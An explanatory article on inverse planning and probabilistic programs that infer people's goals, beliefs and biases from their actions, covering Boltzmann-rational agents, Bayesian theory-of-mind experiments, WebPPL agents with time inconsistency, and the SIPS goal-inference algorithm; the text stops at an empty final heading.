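# Probabilistic programs as inspectable models of human goals and beliefs

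## Inverse planning and probabilistic programs

Inverse planning infers a person's goals and beliefs from their actions. In artificial intelligence, a planner is a procedure that takes a goal and a description of the world and works out which actions to take. Inverse planning starts from observed actions and looks for the goals and beliefs that would have led a planner to take them. Cognitive scientists developed the method as an account of theory of mind, the ability to attribute goals, beliefs and other mental states to an agent and to predict its behaviour from them. Engineers have since used it in robots and assistive systems that must infer what their users are trying to do. Some of these systems express their model of the person as a probabilistic program, a program that makes random choices and so defines a probability distribution over its runs.

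Dennett's *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) describes an older, informal version of this idea from philosophy. To predict a thing's behaviour, we attribute beliefs and desires to it, work out what it would be rational for it to do given them, and expect it to do that. Anything whose behaviour can be predicted this way counts as an intentional system, whatever its insides are like. Inverse planning makes this strategy quantitative and reverses it, inferring beliefs and desires from behaviour.

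### One lunch, two hypotheses

Suppose Ana leaves her office to get lunch and walks past a nearby noodle bar to a salad café a long walk away. Most onlookers would conclude that she prefers salad. We can reach the same conclusion with a little arithmetic, which also gives its probability.

The onlooker needs a generative model, an explicit account of how the data are produced. Here, it describes how a preference leads to a walk. Suppose Ana prefers either noodles or salad. These two preferences make up the hypothesis space, the set of possibilities the inference considers. If she prefers noodles, a noodle lunch is worth 2 to her and a salad 0. If she prefers salad, a salad is worth 3 and noodles 0. The far trip subtracts 2 from the value of her lunch, and the near trip subtracts nothing.

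Something must also turn these values into behaviour, and this part is the agent model. A perfectly rational Ana would always take the option with the higher value after costs. That assumption is brittle, since one careless choice would then rule out her true preference for good. Most work on inverse planning uses a softer rule. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value times a rationality parameter β:

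P(action) = exp(β × value of the action) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions

At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and as β grows it takes the best option almost every time. With β = 1, the rule gives these figures for Ana:

| If Ana prefers | Value of the near noodle bar | Value of the far café | Probability that she goes far |
|---|---|---|---|
| noodles | 2 − 0 = 2 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0.018 |
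| salad | 0 − 0 = 0 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 0.731 |

The last column holds the likelihoods. A likelihood is the probability of the data under a hypothesis; the prior is the probability of the hypothesis before the data, and the posterior its probability afterwards. Bayes' rule makes the posterior proportional to the prior times the likelihood. If the onlooker starts with no opinion and gives each preference a prior of 0.5, the posterior for salad is

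(0.5 × 0.731) ÷ (0.5 × 0.731 + 0.5 × 0.018) = 0.976

The long walk to the café makes Ana's choice stronger evidence that she prefers salad. If the two places had been side by side, with no walk to either, the same choice would have put the probability of salad at 0.889, because a noodle-lover chooses the café more often when no walk is needed. If Ana had stopped at the noodle bar, the onlooker would have learned much less. A salad-lover settles for the nearer bar about 27% of the time, so the posterior for salad would have dropped only to 0.215. This gives odds of under four to one for noodles, compared with about forty to one for salad after the long walk.

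Observing a person's action helps distinguish two goals only to the extent that the goals predict different actions. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) turns this into a procedure. For each state, a robot computes how much the candidate goals differ in their predictions of the person's next move. Observing the person is most informative in the states where these predictions differ most.

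The answer also depends on the prior and on β, neither of which Ana's walk supplies. An onlooker who knows that nine in ten of Ana's colleagues prefer noodles might give salad a prior of 0.1, and would end with a posterior of 0.819. With the original prior, the posterior for salad falls to 0.839 at β = 0.5, since a more erratic Ana could have wandered past the noodle bar for no reason, and exceeds 0.999 at β = 2. β has meaning only relative to the scale of the utilities (halving β and doubling every utility and cost changes no probability), so somebody has to choose or measure it for each application. For a system in which a person and a machine share control, *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) sets β to 10, a value fitted to 1,968 cursor trajectories with known targets. The basic method has changed little over the years. *Probabilistic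 Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) still uses a goal recogniser that combines an explicit prior over goals with a Boltzmann likelihood.

### From one choice to a sequence

Ana made a single choice, but someone cooking a meal makes hundreds, and each one changes what is possible next. The standard description of such a problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state, a reward for each state, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The agent in an MDP sees the whole state, whereas in a partially observable MDP (POMDP) it sees only part and has to act on its beliefs about the rest, as Ana would if she did not know whether the café was open.

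For MDPs, the Boltzmann rule uses an action's long-run value, usually written Q, instead of its immediate value. Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted reward that the agent can expect if it acts as well as possible from then on. Computing Q means solving the planning problem, and an inverse planner has to do that for every goal it considers, which is the main reason the inverse problem takes so much more computation than the forward one.

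Machine learning researchers study the same problem under the name inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a reward function from behaviour that is assumed to pursue it. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) gave algorithms for it and described a difficulty that remains today, which is that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. To choose among them, they used a heuristic that picks a reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible.

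Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), put a probability distribution over the whole set of possible rewards. In their small example, a high reward at any one of three states would explain what the agent does, and a method that returns only one answer omits the other two. Their likelihood is the Boltzmann rule applied to Q. On randomly generated MDPs with between 10 and 1,000 states, their estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards than those of the earlier method. However, the agents in these tests were simulated learners and short-sighted planners. The derivation also assumes that the agent tries to maximise its total reward and follows a fixed policy (a rule from states to actions). A person who is still exploring or learning while acting violates one of these assumptions.

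### The maze experiments

None of this establishes that people interpret one another this way. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum tested whether they do in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009). Sixteen participants watched animations of a dot, described in the instructions as an intelligent alien, moving through a maze of 17 by 9 squares towards one of three goals marked A, B and C. A wall stood in the way, unbroken in some mazes and with a gap in others. Each of the 99 animations stopped partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was.

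The models that Baker and colleagues compared with these ratings represent the maze as an MDP. The agent receives a penalty of 1 for each straight step and √2 for each diagonal step until it reaches its goal, and the Boltzmann rule turns these penalties into action probabilities. Three of the models differ only in their prior over goals. In the simplest, the agent has one goal and keeps it. In another, it can switch goals on the way, and in the third, it can have a subgoal, which is a square it means to visit first. The alternative to all three was a heuristic with hardly any memory, under which the goal is probably whatever the dot last moved towards.

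The mazes with a gap show most clearly what inverse planning adds. Suppose the dot walks around the wall although the gap offered a shorter way to B. A few steps later, its heading fits A and B equally well. Participants still rated A nearly twice as likely as B, and the inverse planning models reproduced this, because a dot bound for B would have used the gap. The heuristic rated the two goals about equally. Ana's noodle bar is the same kind of evidence, because it was an easier option that she passed up.

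In a second experiment, 16 participants saw a longer path and then judged which goal the alien had had in mind at an earlier point. In a third, 23 participants watched an alien complete up to four journeys and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting place. The correlations between model and participants, which Baker and colleagues cross-validated to guard against overfitting, were as follows:

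| Model | Goal at the pause | Goal at an earlier point | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goals | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal with a subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last-movement heuristic | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the experiment that produced the 0.97, the heuristic reached 0.96, and the gap trials account for most of the difference. The third experiment is better evidence for planning with structured goals. It also shows that no single prior over goals fits best in every experiment. Baker and colleagues suggest that participants worked out from the animations what kind of goal the dots had. This has some support, because in each experiment the prior that best explained the dots' paths also best matched the ratings. The best-fitting β also varied, from 0.5 for changing goals in the second experiment to 5 for subgoals in the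 third.

The models matched observers' guesses about the dot's goals. Because the experimenters laid out the paths, the dot had no real goals to check those guesses against, and a model that agrees with observers this closely could share all of their mistakes. The agents also saw the whole maze. Baker and colleagues left reasoning about beliefs to later work because it requires partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which optimal planning is computationally intractable.

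### Church, WebPPL and Gen

Baker and colleagues derived the inference separately for each of their priors, in an appendix. Probabilistic programming languages take over that labour. The researcher writes the generative model as a program and adds the observation, and a general-purpose algorithm computes the posterior. In pseudocode, Ana's lunch looks like this:

```
prefers = pick "noodles" or "salad", each with probability 0.5
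utility = {noodles: 2, salad: 0} if prefers is "noodles"
          {noodles: 0, salad: 3} if prefers is "salad"
cost    = {noodles: 0, salad: 2}
lunch   = pick a place with probability proportional to
          exp(1 × (utility[place] − cost[place]))
condition: lunch is "salad"
return prefers
```

The first line is a random choice that represents the prior, and the lines up to `lunch` are the agent model. The condition throws away every run in which Ana eats noodles. In 10,000 runs, she will reach the café about 3,745 times. She prefers salad in about 3,655 of those runs and noodles in about 90, so the probability that she prefers salad is again 0.976 (3,655/3,745), although the code never uses Bayes' rule explicitly.

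The programming language Church, which dates from 2008, extends Lisp with random primitives such as `flip`, a coin toss, and with an operation called `query` that samples from a program's runs subject to a condition. *Church* (Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues, 2012) first explains conditions through rejection sampling, which runs a program repeatedly and keeps the runs that fit. In the paper's planning example, a player advances one square at a time and wants to finish beyond square 5, but going on a red light risks a return to the start. The program conditions on the player earning the reward and returns the first action. The player goes through red lights near the start, where there is little to lose, and does so less as the finish line approaches. Planning can therefore be written as a query, and since one query can sit inside another, a programmer can do inverse planning by placing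 the planner inside a query that represents an observer.

In *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought*, Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum state a theorem that any computable probability distribution is the distribution of some program in the small calculus underlying Church. In principle, then, such a language can express any model of a person that a computer could run. But inference can require many runs. If Ana went to the café on twenty days in a row and the program had to reproduce all twenty choices, rejection sampling would keep about one run in a thousand. Church therefore also has an algorithm that keeps one run and repeatedly revises single random choices within it, accepting or rejecting each revision so that the runs it visits come to follow the posterior. Goodman and colleagues conceded that their implementation was still too slow for typical uses in machine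 learning.

Later languages were largely designed to address that problem. In *The Design and Implementation of Probabilistic Programming Languages*, Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2014) built WebPPL inside JavaScript and gave it several inference algorithms. These range from listing every possible run, which becomes impractical as random choices multiply, to approximate methods that follow a limited sample of runs. Owain Evans and three collaborators then released a web book of WebPPL agents for MDPs and POMDPs, including agents with human biases. In *Gen*, Cusumano-Towner, Saad and colleagues (2018) let users write their own inference algorithms to suit the model. Gen programs can combine models written in Julia with neural networks, and on some problems Gen ran several orders of magnitude faster than existing systems. A more recent language, memo, is designed for modelling minds that reason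 about other minds.

### Reading a model of the user

Ana's program contains eight numbers: one prior, four utilities, two costs and β. Anyone who doubts one of them can change it and run the program again. Raising the cost of the walk from 2 to 3 raises the posterior for salad from 0.976 to 0.987. Research systems can be nearly as easy to inspect. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) describes an inverse planner in Gen with equal priors, a β of 0.5 and action costs of 3 points for a move, 5 for an interaction and 1 for an observation. The researchers set all these values in advance and kept them the same across four experiments. Neural networks trained on people's choices, such as the reward models that developers use to train chatbots, store what they learn in their weights, and no single weight represents the cost of a walk.

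People overseeing an AI system might find its view of human goals easier to check if it were written as a program rather than held in network weights. The program for Ana's lunch is plainly easier to check, as far as its stated assumptions go. But suppose she crossed town to meet a friend. The program would still return 0.976 for salad, because its hypothesis space does not include friends, and an inspector could approve all eight numbers without noticing the omission. A program that included friends, moods, budgets and mistaken beliefs would be right about Ana more often. It would also be much longer and might well use neural networks for some of its parts, so it is far from obvious how much easier it would still be to check.

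## Writing a person's beliefs, desires and biases as a program

The program for Ana's lunch assumes that she knows which places are open. People seldom assume that much about each other. An onlooker who remembered that the noodle bar had shut for repairs the week before might wonder whether Ana went to the café because she thought the noodle bar was still shut. To represent this possibility, the program needs a variable for what Ana believes, and the agent model has to compute the value of her options from that belief instead of the facts.

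### A third explanation for Ana's walk

Suppose the bar is open, but Ana passes on the far side of the street and cannot see its door. The new hypothesis is that she prefers noodles and believes the bar is closed. Under this hypothesis, she expects a trip to the bar to be wasted and worth −3 to her, while the café is still worth 0 − 2 = −2. At β = 1, she goes to the café with probability 0.731. The onlooker gives this hypothesis a prior of 0.10 and divides the remaining 0.90 equally between the two original hypotheses, under which Ana believes the bar is open.

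| Ana prefers | She believes the bar is | Prior | Value of the bar | Value of the café | Probability that she goes far | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| salad | open | 0.45 | 0 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.80 |
| noodles | open | 0.45 | 2 | −2 | 0.018 | 0.02 |
| noodles | closed | 0.10 | −3 | −2 | 0.731 | 0.18 |

The probability that Ana prefers salad is now 0.80, down from 0.976 in the program with two hypotheses. Nearly all of the difference has gone to the hypothesis that she prefers noodles but has the mistaken belief. With these numbers, the walk is equally likely under this hypothesis and under a taste for salad, so it leaves the prior odds between the two unchanged at 4.5 to one. The odds would stay the same even if Ana took this walk every day for a month, as long as she didn't revise her belief.

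Knowing what Ana has seen would help. Suppose she walks past the bar's window, where she can see people eating, and carries on to the café. A noodle-lover who had thought the bar was closed would now see that it was open, and would carry on with a probability of only 0.018. The posterior probability that Ana prefers salad rises to 0.97. To infer this, the onlooker has to track Ana's tastes, what she can see, and how that changes her beliefs.

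### Perceiving, updating, planning and acting

Cognitive scientists have built these steps into a general model. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum presented an early version in *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2011), and Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, gave it its fullest test. In their model, a person does four things at every moment:

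1. The person perceives whatever is in their line of sight.
2. They update their belief, which is a probability distribution over possible states of the world, by Bayes' rule.
3. They plan, working out the long-run value of each action given this belief, their desires and a small cost for every step.
4. They act, choosing among the actions by the Boltzmann rule.

Together these steps describe an agent in a POMDP. The observer works backwards through them. Say that a person in situation S has desires D and starts with belief B₀. They receive a percept P, arrive at a new belief B₁ and take action A. Writing B for the two beliefs together, the observer's posterior is

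P(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) × P(B₁ | P, B₀) × P(P | S) × P(B₀, D, S)

The last factor is the prior. The other three, from right to left, are the probabilities of seeing P in that situation, moving from B₀ to B₁ after seeing it, and choosing A given B₁ and those desires. For a whole path, the observer repeats the calculation at each step. The model allows the person's beliefs to change between steps but holds their desires fixed.

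Belief and desire appear in the same factor, P(A | B₁, D), so an observer cannot infer one without considering the other. An observer who is sure that Ana thought the bar was open can conclude that she likes salad, while one who is sure that she loves noodles can conclude that she thought the bar was closed.

### The food-truck experiment

Baker and colleagues tested the model with short animations of a student looking for lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) serve the campus, but there are only two parking spots. In one animation, the student leaves his office and sees the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it and around a building until he can see the Lebanese truck in the far spot. Then he goes back to the Korean truck. On average, participants judged that he wanted Mexican food most and had probably believed that the Mexican truck was in the far spot. The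 Mexican truck never appears on the screen, so participants could not have reached this answer by assuming that the student's goal was whatever he walked towards.

The first experiment had 78 scenarios, which varied the trucks present, the buildings, the starting point and the path. Sixteen participants from an MIT pool rated on seven-point scales how much the student liked each truck. They also rated how strongly he had believed, before setting out, that the far spot held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing.

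A second experiment, with 176 online participants, reversed the task. Participants knew the student's order of preference among three food carts, but could not see the carts and had to infer their locations from his path. His first and second choices might also be closed. Suppose he looks at the northern spot, goes on to the western one, then returns to the northern one to eat. The best explanation is that his second choice is in the north and his favourite is in the west, but closed. Participants overwhelmingly picked that arrangement.

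The full model had three rivals. One, called TrueBelief, assumes that the student knows where every truck is, and another, NoCost, assumes that walking costs him nothing. The third is a heuristic without any mental states. It converts movement towards or away from each spot into ratings, using weights fitted to the participants' own answers (10 weights in the first experiment and 48 in the second). The cross-validated correlations with human judgements were as follows:

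| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| TrueBelief | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| NoCost | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion heuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The results for desires are the best evidence for joint inference. TrueBelief differs from the full model only in assuming that the student is never ignorant or wrong, yet it also does worse at predicting what people think he wants. The results for beliefs are less decisive because the motion heuristic did as well as the full model, although the heuristic's predictions mostly fell into two clusters with little variation within each.

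The 0.91 correlation for desires comes from distinguishing seven broad types of scenario, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and coming back. Within a type, the model's predictions were almost unrelated to the small differences in participants' desire ratings (a partial correlation of 0.07), so the fit is less detailed than the number of scenarios makes it seem. For beliefs, the model predicted some of the variation within types (a partial correlation of 0.28).

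As in the maze experiments, the model might reproduce its participants' mistakes. Baker and colleagues suggest that people plan quite efficiently when walking to food, so assuming rationality gives the right answer there. They also suggest that observers may make the same assumption in situations where people plan badly. Their analysis covers only 73 of the 78 scenarios because the student's path in the other five made no sense for a rational agent.

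### Temptation and time inconsistency

People often take such paths. For example, someone might smoke every day despite knowing the risks and repeatedly trying to quit. A Boltzmann-rational model can explain this behaviour by a strong preference for smoking or by a very low β. The first explanation doesn't account for the attempts to quit. The second treats the smoking as random error, even though anyone who knows the person could predict it.

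*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) added systematic errors of this sort to the agent model. Its agents can have false beliefs and can be time-inconsistent, meaning they make plans and later abandon them. The inconsistency comes from hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where the constant k sets how impatient the agent is.

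With k = 1 and steps of one day, the agent prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the delayed $110 is worth only $55 to it now. The preference reverses if both payments are 30 days further away, since $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 now and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23. The agent therefore plans to wait for the larger sum, then changes its mind when day 30 arrives. Exponential discounting never produces this reversal, because it multiplies a reward by the same factor for each day of delay, which keeps the ratio between the two discounted values constant.

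An agent like this needs some view of its own future choices in order to plan. A naive planner assumes that its future self will weigh the options as it weighs them now. A sophisticated planner predicts the change of mind. With β for the noise parameter that Evans and colleagues write as α, both follow the same two formulas:

P(a | s, d) ∝ exp(β × EU(s, a, d))

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) ÷ (1 + kd) + the expected value of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

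Here s is the current state, a is an action, U is the utility, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The delay d is how far ahead the agent is imagining, with d = 0 for the action it actually takes. The two planners differ only in how they imagine choosing a′. The naive planner uses the first formula with a delay of d + 1, while the sophisticated planner uses a delay of 0, because that will be the delay when the agent makes the choice.

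Evans and colleagues illustrate this with Alice, who is naive, and Beth, who is sophisticated. Both think a vegetarian café is the best place to eat, but doughnuts tempt them. A doughnut chain has one branch near their starting point and an identical one slightly farther away, on the direct route to the café. To work through the formulas with invented numbers, suppose a doughnut is worth 4, a café meal is worth 10 and k = 1, with no noise and no penalty for walking.

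| Option | Value at the start | Value at the door of the second branch |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest doughnut branch, 3 steps away | 4/4 = 1.00 | – |
| Second branch, 4 steps away | 4/5 = 0.80 | 4/1 = 4.00 |
| Café by the direct route, 6 steps | 10/7 = 1.43 | 10/3 = 3.33 |
| Café by a detour, 8 steps | 10/9 = 1.11 | – |

Alice sets out for the café by the direct route, but at the second doughnut shop branch she gives in and buys a doughnut. Her path is inefficient whatever she wants, because someone who preferred doughnuts would have gone to the nearest branch. Beth foresees that the direct route would end in a doughnut, worth 0.80 to her now, so she takes the detour. If there were no detour, she would go straight to the nearest branch.

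To infer an agent's preferences, Evans and colleagues treat its utilities, initial beliefs, discount constant k, noise level and type of planner as unknowns. Each restaurant has one utility on arrival and another a step later, so a doughnut can be pleasant at first and regrettable afterwards. The priors are uniform over a grid of values, and WebPPL enumerates all the combinations.

Alice's path then means either that her choices are very noisy or that she plans naively. If she is naive, she must value the café more than a doughnut, but not by enough to resist the doughnut. Beth's detour becomes ambiguous if it passes a closed noodle shop. She may have been avoiding doughnuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed.

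In another example, an agent eats at the doughnut shop twice and takes the detour to the café once. The model assigns a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café, despite the fewer visits there, because a person trying to avoid temptation would take the detour. In a version without time inconsistency, the inference is that the agent prefers doughnuts and that the café visit was noise.

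Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same paths. In the first experiment, 120 participants knew that the agent had accurate beliefs, and they had already seen two episodes suggesting that the agent preferred the café. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3. The highest-rated explanation was that Alice had given in to temptation and, for the other path, that Beth had avoided it.

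The second experiment omitted this background information. Participants wrote their own explanations, 31 for Alice's path and 40 for Beth's, and the researchers sorted these into categories. The three most common explanations for each path were also the model's top three. Mistaken beliefs and plain preferences (such as liking the second doughnut branch better) ranked above time inconsistency. The model produces this order because temptation explains the paths only for a narrow range of utilities.

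In the third experiment, 50 participants saw the three visits and said which place the agent preferred. Evans and colleagues report that 54% chose the café, close to the model's 0.59. This is weak support for the model, because 27 people out of 50 is hard to distinguish from an even split, and the share of people who choose an answer is not the same as one observer's degree of belief in it. The first two experiments are better evidence that people explain odd paths by temptation and ignorance. None of the three experiments could check whether the explanations were correct, and Evans and colleagues call for standards of evaluation other than human judgement.

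### Building agents from interchangeable functions

In the web book by Evans, Stuhlmüller, John Salvatier and Daniel Filan, *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, readers can edit such agents and run them in a browser. Each agent consists of a few short functions. `transition` describes how actions change the world, and `utility` describes what the agent wants. `expectedUtility` estimates how well an action will turn out, and `act` chooses one. In pseudocode, a hyperbolic discounter looks like this:

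```
act(state, delay):
    action = pick any available action
    weight this run by exp(β × expectedUtility(state, action, delay))
    return action

expectedUtility(state, action, delay):
    now = utility(state, action) / (1 + k × delay)
    if the episode is over: return now
    next   = transition(state, action)
    choice = act(next, delay + 1)     # naive planner
    return now + average of expectedUtility(next, choice, delay + 1)
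```

Each function calls the other because the value of an action depends on what the agent will do afterwards. If every call is computed from scratch, the running time grows exponentially with the number of steps the agent looks ahead. The book's programs therefore store each result and reuse it when the same state comes up again, which makes the growth polynomial.

A separate function, `simulate`, runs the agent in the actual world. Keeping it apart from `expectedUtility` means that the agent's picture of the future can be wrong without any change to the world itself. Most of the book's agents differ from the one above by a line or two:

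| Kind of person | Change to the program |
|---|---|
| Patient and consistent | Set k to 0 |
| Sophisticated about temptation | Replace `act(next, delay + 1)` with `act(next, 0)` |
| Unsure about the world | Give `act` a belief instead of the state, and add a function that updates it |
| Short-sighted about rewards | Make imagined time run out after a fixed number of steps |
| Short-sighted about learning | Make the imagined future self stop updating its belief after a fixed number of steps |

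The last change produces a familiar error. Suppose two restaurants stand side by side several blocks away, one excellent and the other terrible, and a visitor does not know which is which. On arrival, the visitor could tell by looking through the windows. A visitor who is short-sighted about learning plans as if they would still be unable to tell the two apart once there, so they settle for somewhere closer.

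The chapter on joint inference uses these agents to model a procrastinator with a ten-day deadline. Doing the work lowers the procrastinator's utility by 1, each day of waiting takes 0.1 off the eventual reward, and the observer does not know how large the reward is. The procrastinator waits until the last possible day and then works.

The formulas show why a naive discounter would do this. Take k = 2 and a reward of 4, two of the values the program includes. Working today is worth −1 + 4/3 = 0.33, because the cost comes now and the reward a day later. Working tomorrow looks better, at −1/3 + 3.9/5 = 0.45. The next day, waiting another day again looks better. On the last day the agent can no longer wait, and working is still worth slightly more than giving up. A consistent agent with the same reward would have worked on the first day.

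The book compares two observers. One assumes that the procrastinator is consistent apart from random noise, and the other also allows for naive discounting. With two days left, the first observer has concluded that the person does not care about the reward and gives a probability of 0.005 that they will do the work at the last minute, while the second gives about 0.2. When the person does do the work, the first observer has to conclude that they are extremely erratic and care about the reward after all. The second mainly raises its estimate of how much they care about the reward.

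The same method applies to someone who always orders the dish they know. An observer who assumes optimal planning infers that the person likes the dish. This inference is stronger when the person has more meals ahead, because they would have more chances to enjoy a better dish if they found one. An observer who allows for short-sightedness draws a weaker conclusion. In both examples, considering more hypotheses helps the observer avoid a confident mistake but leaves more possibilities open. A separate problem is that no amount of observed behaviour could settle some questions about a person.

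### Slips, confused goals and people who are still learning

People also make mistakes for reasons other than temptation and ignorance. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent model with a separate subroutine for each of three sources of error. A person may briefly confuse the goal with a similar one, plan only a few steps ahead, or carry out a step wrongly, for example by dropping a block in the wrong place.

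In one of their experiments, 27 participants watched an agent stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words. In one animation, the agent built "paer" before correcting it to "pear". Participants recognised the intended word as soon as all four letters were in the stack. The full model did too, because its goal subroutine sometimes shuffles the letters of the intended word. The Boltzmann model cannot represent misspellings, so it treated every block as a step towards the correct spelling and favoured words such as "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

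Across all 16 animations, the full model's correlation with participants' judgements was 0.86. In a second domain, a maze with locked doors and gems, the correlation was 0.87, based on 18 participants. Both figures were higher than for the Boltzmann model and for versions with one subroutine removed. Alanqary and colleagues chose the parameters to maximise these correlations, but the full model still had the highest correlation under most other settings.

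Simpler models slightly outperformed it on the maze animations that contained only wrong steps and on the block animations with errors of planning or execution. The Boltzmann model handled short-sighted plans in the block task well, perhaps because the agent recovered within a move or two, so the errors looked like noise. The extra subroutines helped most when an error lasted long enough to look like pursuit of another goal.

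Participants were better at inferring goals despite mistakes than at describing the mistakes. When asked afterwards, 70% of those in the block task noticed a mistake, but they correctly identified errors of execution only 20% of the time. The experiment therefore supports the model's conclusions about goals more than its account of the mistakes.

Like Ramachandran and Amir's method, all these models assume that the person has finished learning how to act, so they could infer the wrong preferences from the early lunches of someone new to a city. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches such a person improve. It considers learners whose average loss compared with the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero, and learners whose choices converge to those of a Boltzmann-rational agent that plans optimally. For each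 kind of learner, the paper proves guarantees for some methods of inferring the reward and proves that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

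## Inferring goals from actions as they unfold

The observers described so far do most of their planning in advance, because they need the value of every action under every goal before they can interpret any step. A computer can calculate these values for a campus with two parking spots, but not for larger worlds. An app that offers Ana directions also has to infer her destination while she is still on her way.

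The standard method for computing these values is value iteration. It starts with a rough value for every state and repeatedly updates each one using the values of the states that can follow it, until the values stop changing much. The work grows with the number of states, which doubles with each added yes-or-no fact, such as whether a door is open or a key has been picked up. A hundred such facts give 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰. A computer that updated a billion states per second would need tens of trillions of years to update each state once for a single goal.

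*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models agents that plan only a short way ahead before acting, as a person walking to lunch might. An observer then has to reconstruct only that short stretch of planning, so the paper's algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), needs less computation than older methods. It can also infer a person's goal when their plan goes wrong.

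### A person who plans a little at a time

SIPS describes the world in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal notation for states, actions and goals. A state is a collection of facts, an action has preconditions and effects, and a goal is a fact that the person wants to make true, such as having the blue gem. The prior over goals is a short probabilistic program that picks one. The rest of the agent model, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote in Gen, looks like this in pseudocode:

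```
at each time step:
    if the plan has run out, or does not cover the current state:
        budget = a random number of states to explore
        route  = noisy_search(state, goal, budget)
        plan   = plan + route
    take the action that the plan gives for this state
```

The budget limits how long the person thinks before acting. It follows a negative binomial distribution, which works like repeated tosses of a weighted coin. After exploring each state, the planner continues with probability q and otherwise records a failure, and it stops at the r-th failure. The paper's usual settings, r = 2 and q = 0.95, give an average budget of 38 states. Very short searches are unlikely because they would not help, and very long ones because they would take too much effort.

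The search is a noisy version of A*, a standard algorithm for finding short routes. A* scores each state by f = c + h, where c is the cost of reaching that state and h is a heuristic estimate of the cost from there to the goal. In a maze, for instance, h can be the number of squares to the goal, ignoring walls. Ordinary A* always explores the state with the lowest f next, whereas the noisy version picks a state with probability proportional to exp(−f/γ). If one of two candidates looks one step worse than the other, the planner picks the worse one about once in 22,000 times when γ = 0.1 and about once in eight when γ = 0.5.

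When the budget runs out, the search returns a route to the last state it picked, usually a promising one. The person follows this partial plan, then searches again from where it ends. Ana might take the street that points towards the café and realise only at the end that she has to double back to cross the railway.

Under the Boltzmann rule, an agent makes isolated mistakes. The agent in SIPS follows its plan faithfully, but the plan may be short-sighted, so the agent can head the wrong way for many steps in a row before turning round.

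### Keeping track of many hypotheses

An observer of this agent does not know its goal or its plans, and may see its movements imperfectly. Write g for the goal, and o, s, p and a for the observation, state, plan and action at one step. A prime marks the next step, and p⁻ is the plan from the step before. The posterior over goals is then

P(g | all observations) ∝ P(g) × Σ Π P(o′ | s′) × P(s′ | s, a) × P(a | s, p) × P(p | s, p⁻, g)

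The product runs over the time steps, and the sum runs over every possible history of states, plans and actions. From right to left, the factors are the probabilities of forming or keeping the plan, choosing the action, reaching the next state and observing what the observer observed. There are far too many histories to add up, so SIPS approximates the sum by sequential Monte Carlo. This method keeps a weighted set of hypotheses, called particles, and updates it with each observation. It works as follows:

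1. Draw a set of particles from the prior. Each one holds a goal and a plan, which is empty at first.
2. At each time step, move every particle forward. If its plan already covers this step, moving it needs no further planning. If not, run the planner to extend the plan.
3. Multiply each particle's weight by the probability of the new observation, given the state the particle predicted.
4. When a few particles hold most of the weight, draw a new set from the old one in proportion to the weights.
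5. After redrawing, try to revise each particle, so that the set does not consist of copies of a few survivors.

Step 2 accounts for most of the saving, because the observer never computes a complete plan for any goal in advance, and only a few particles need more planning at any moment.

To illustrate the weights with invented numbers, suppose an agent in a maze wants either a blue gem or a yellow one, and the observer has ten particles for each. The agent turns right at a junction, as planned in nine of the blue particles and two of the yellow ones. SIPS allows for a little noise in the observed position. At the noise level used in the paper, a prediction that is off by one square divides a particle's weight by about 3,000. The nine particles that predicted another direction therefore have almost no weight, and the probability of blue is about 9/11, or 0.82. If only four of the twenty particles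 still match the agent's path a few steps later, the effective number of particles has fallen below a quarter of the total, which triggers SIPS to draw a new set.

Redrawing can eliminate a goal that later turns out to be right. The revisions in step 5 guard against this. Some propose a different goal, favouring goals close to the agent's present position, and simulate a new history for it. Others replan from roughly the point where a particle's predicted path departed from the observed one. An acceptance rule, which Gen computes automatically, keeps these revisions consistent with the posterior. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found the revisions necessary for badly flawed plans but hard to tune, and left them out of their tests of speed and accuracy.

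### Backtracking, failure and speed

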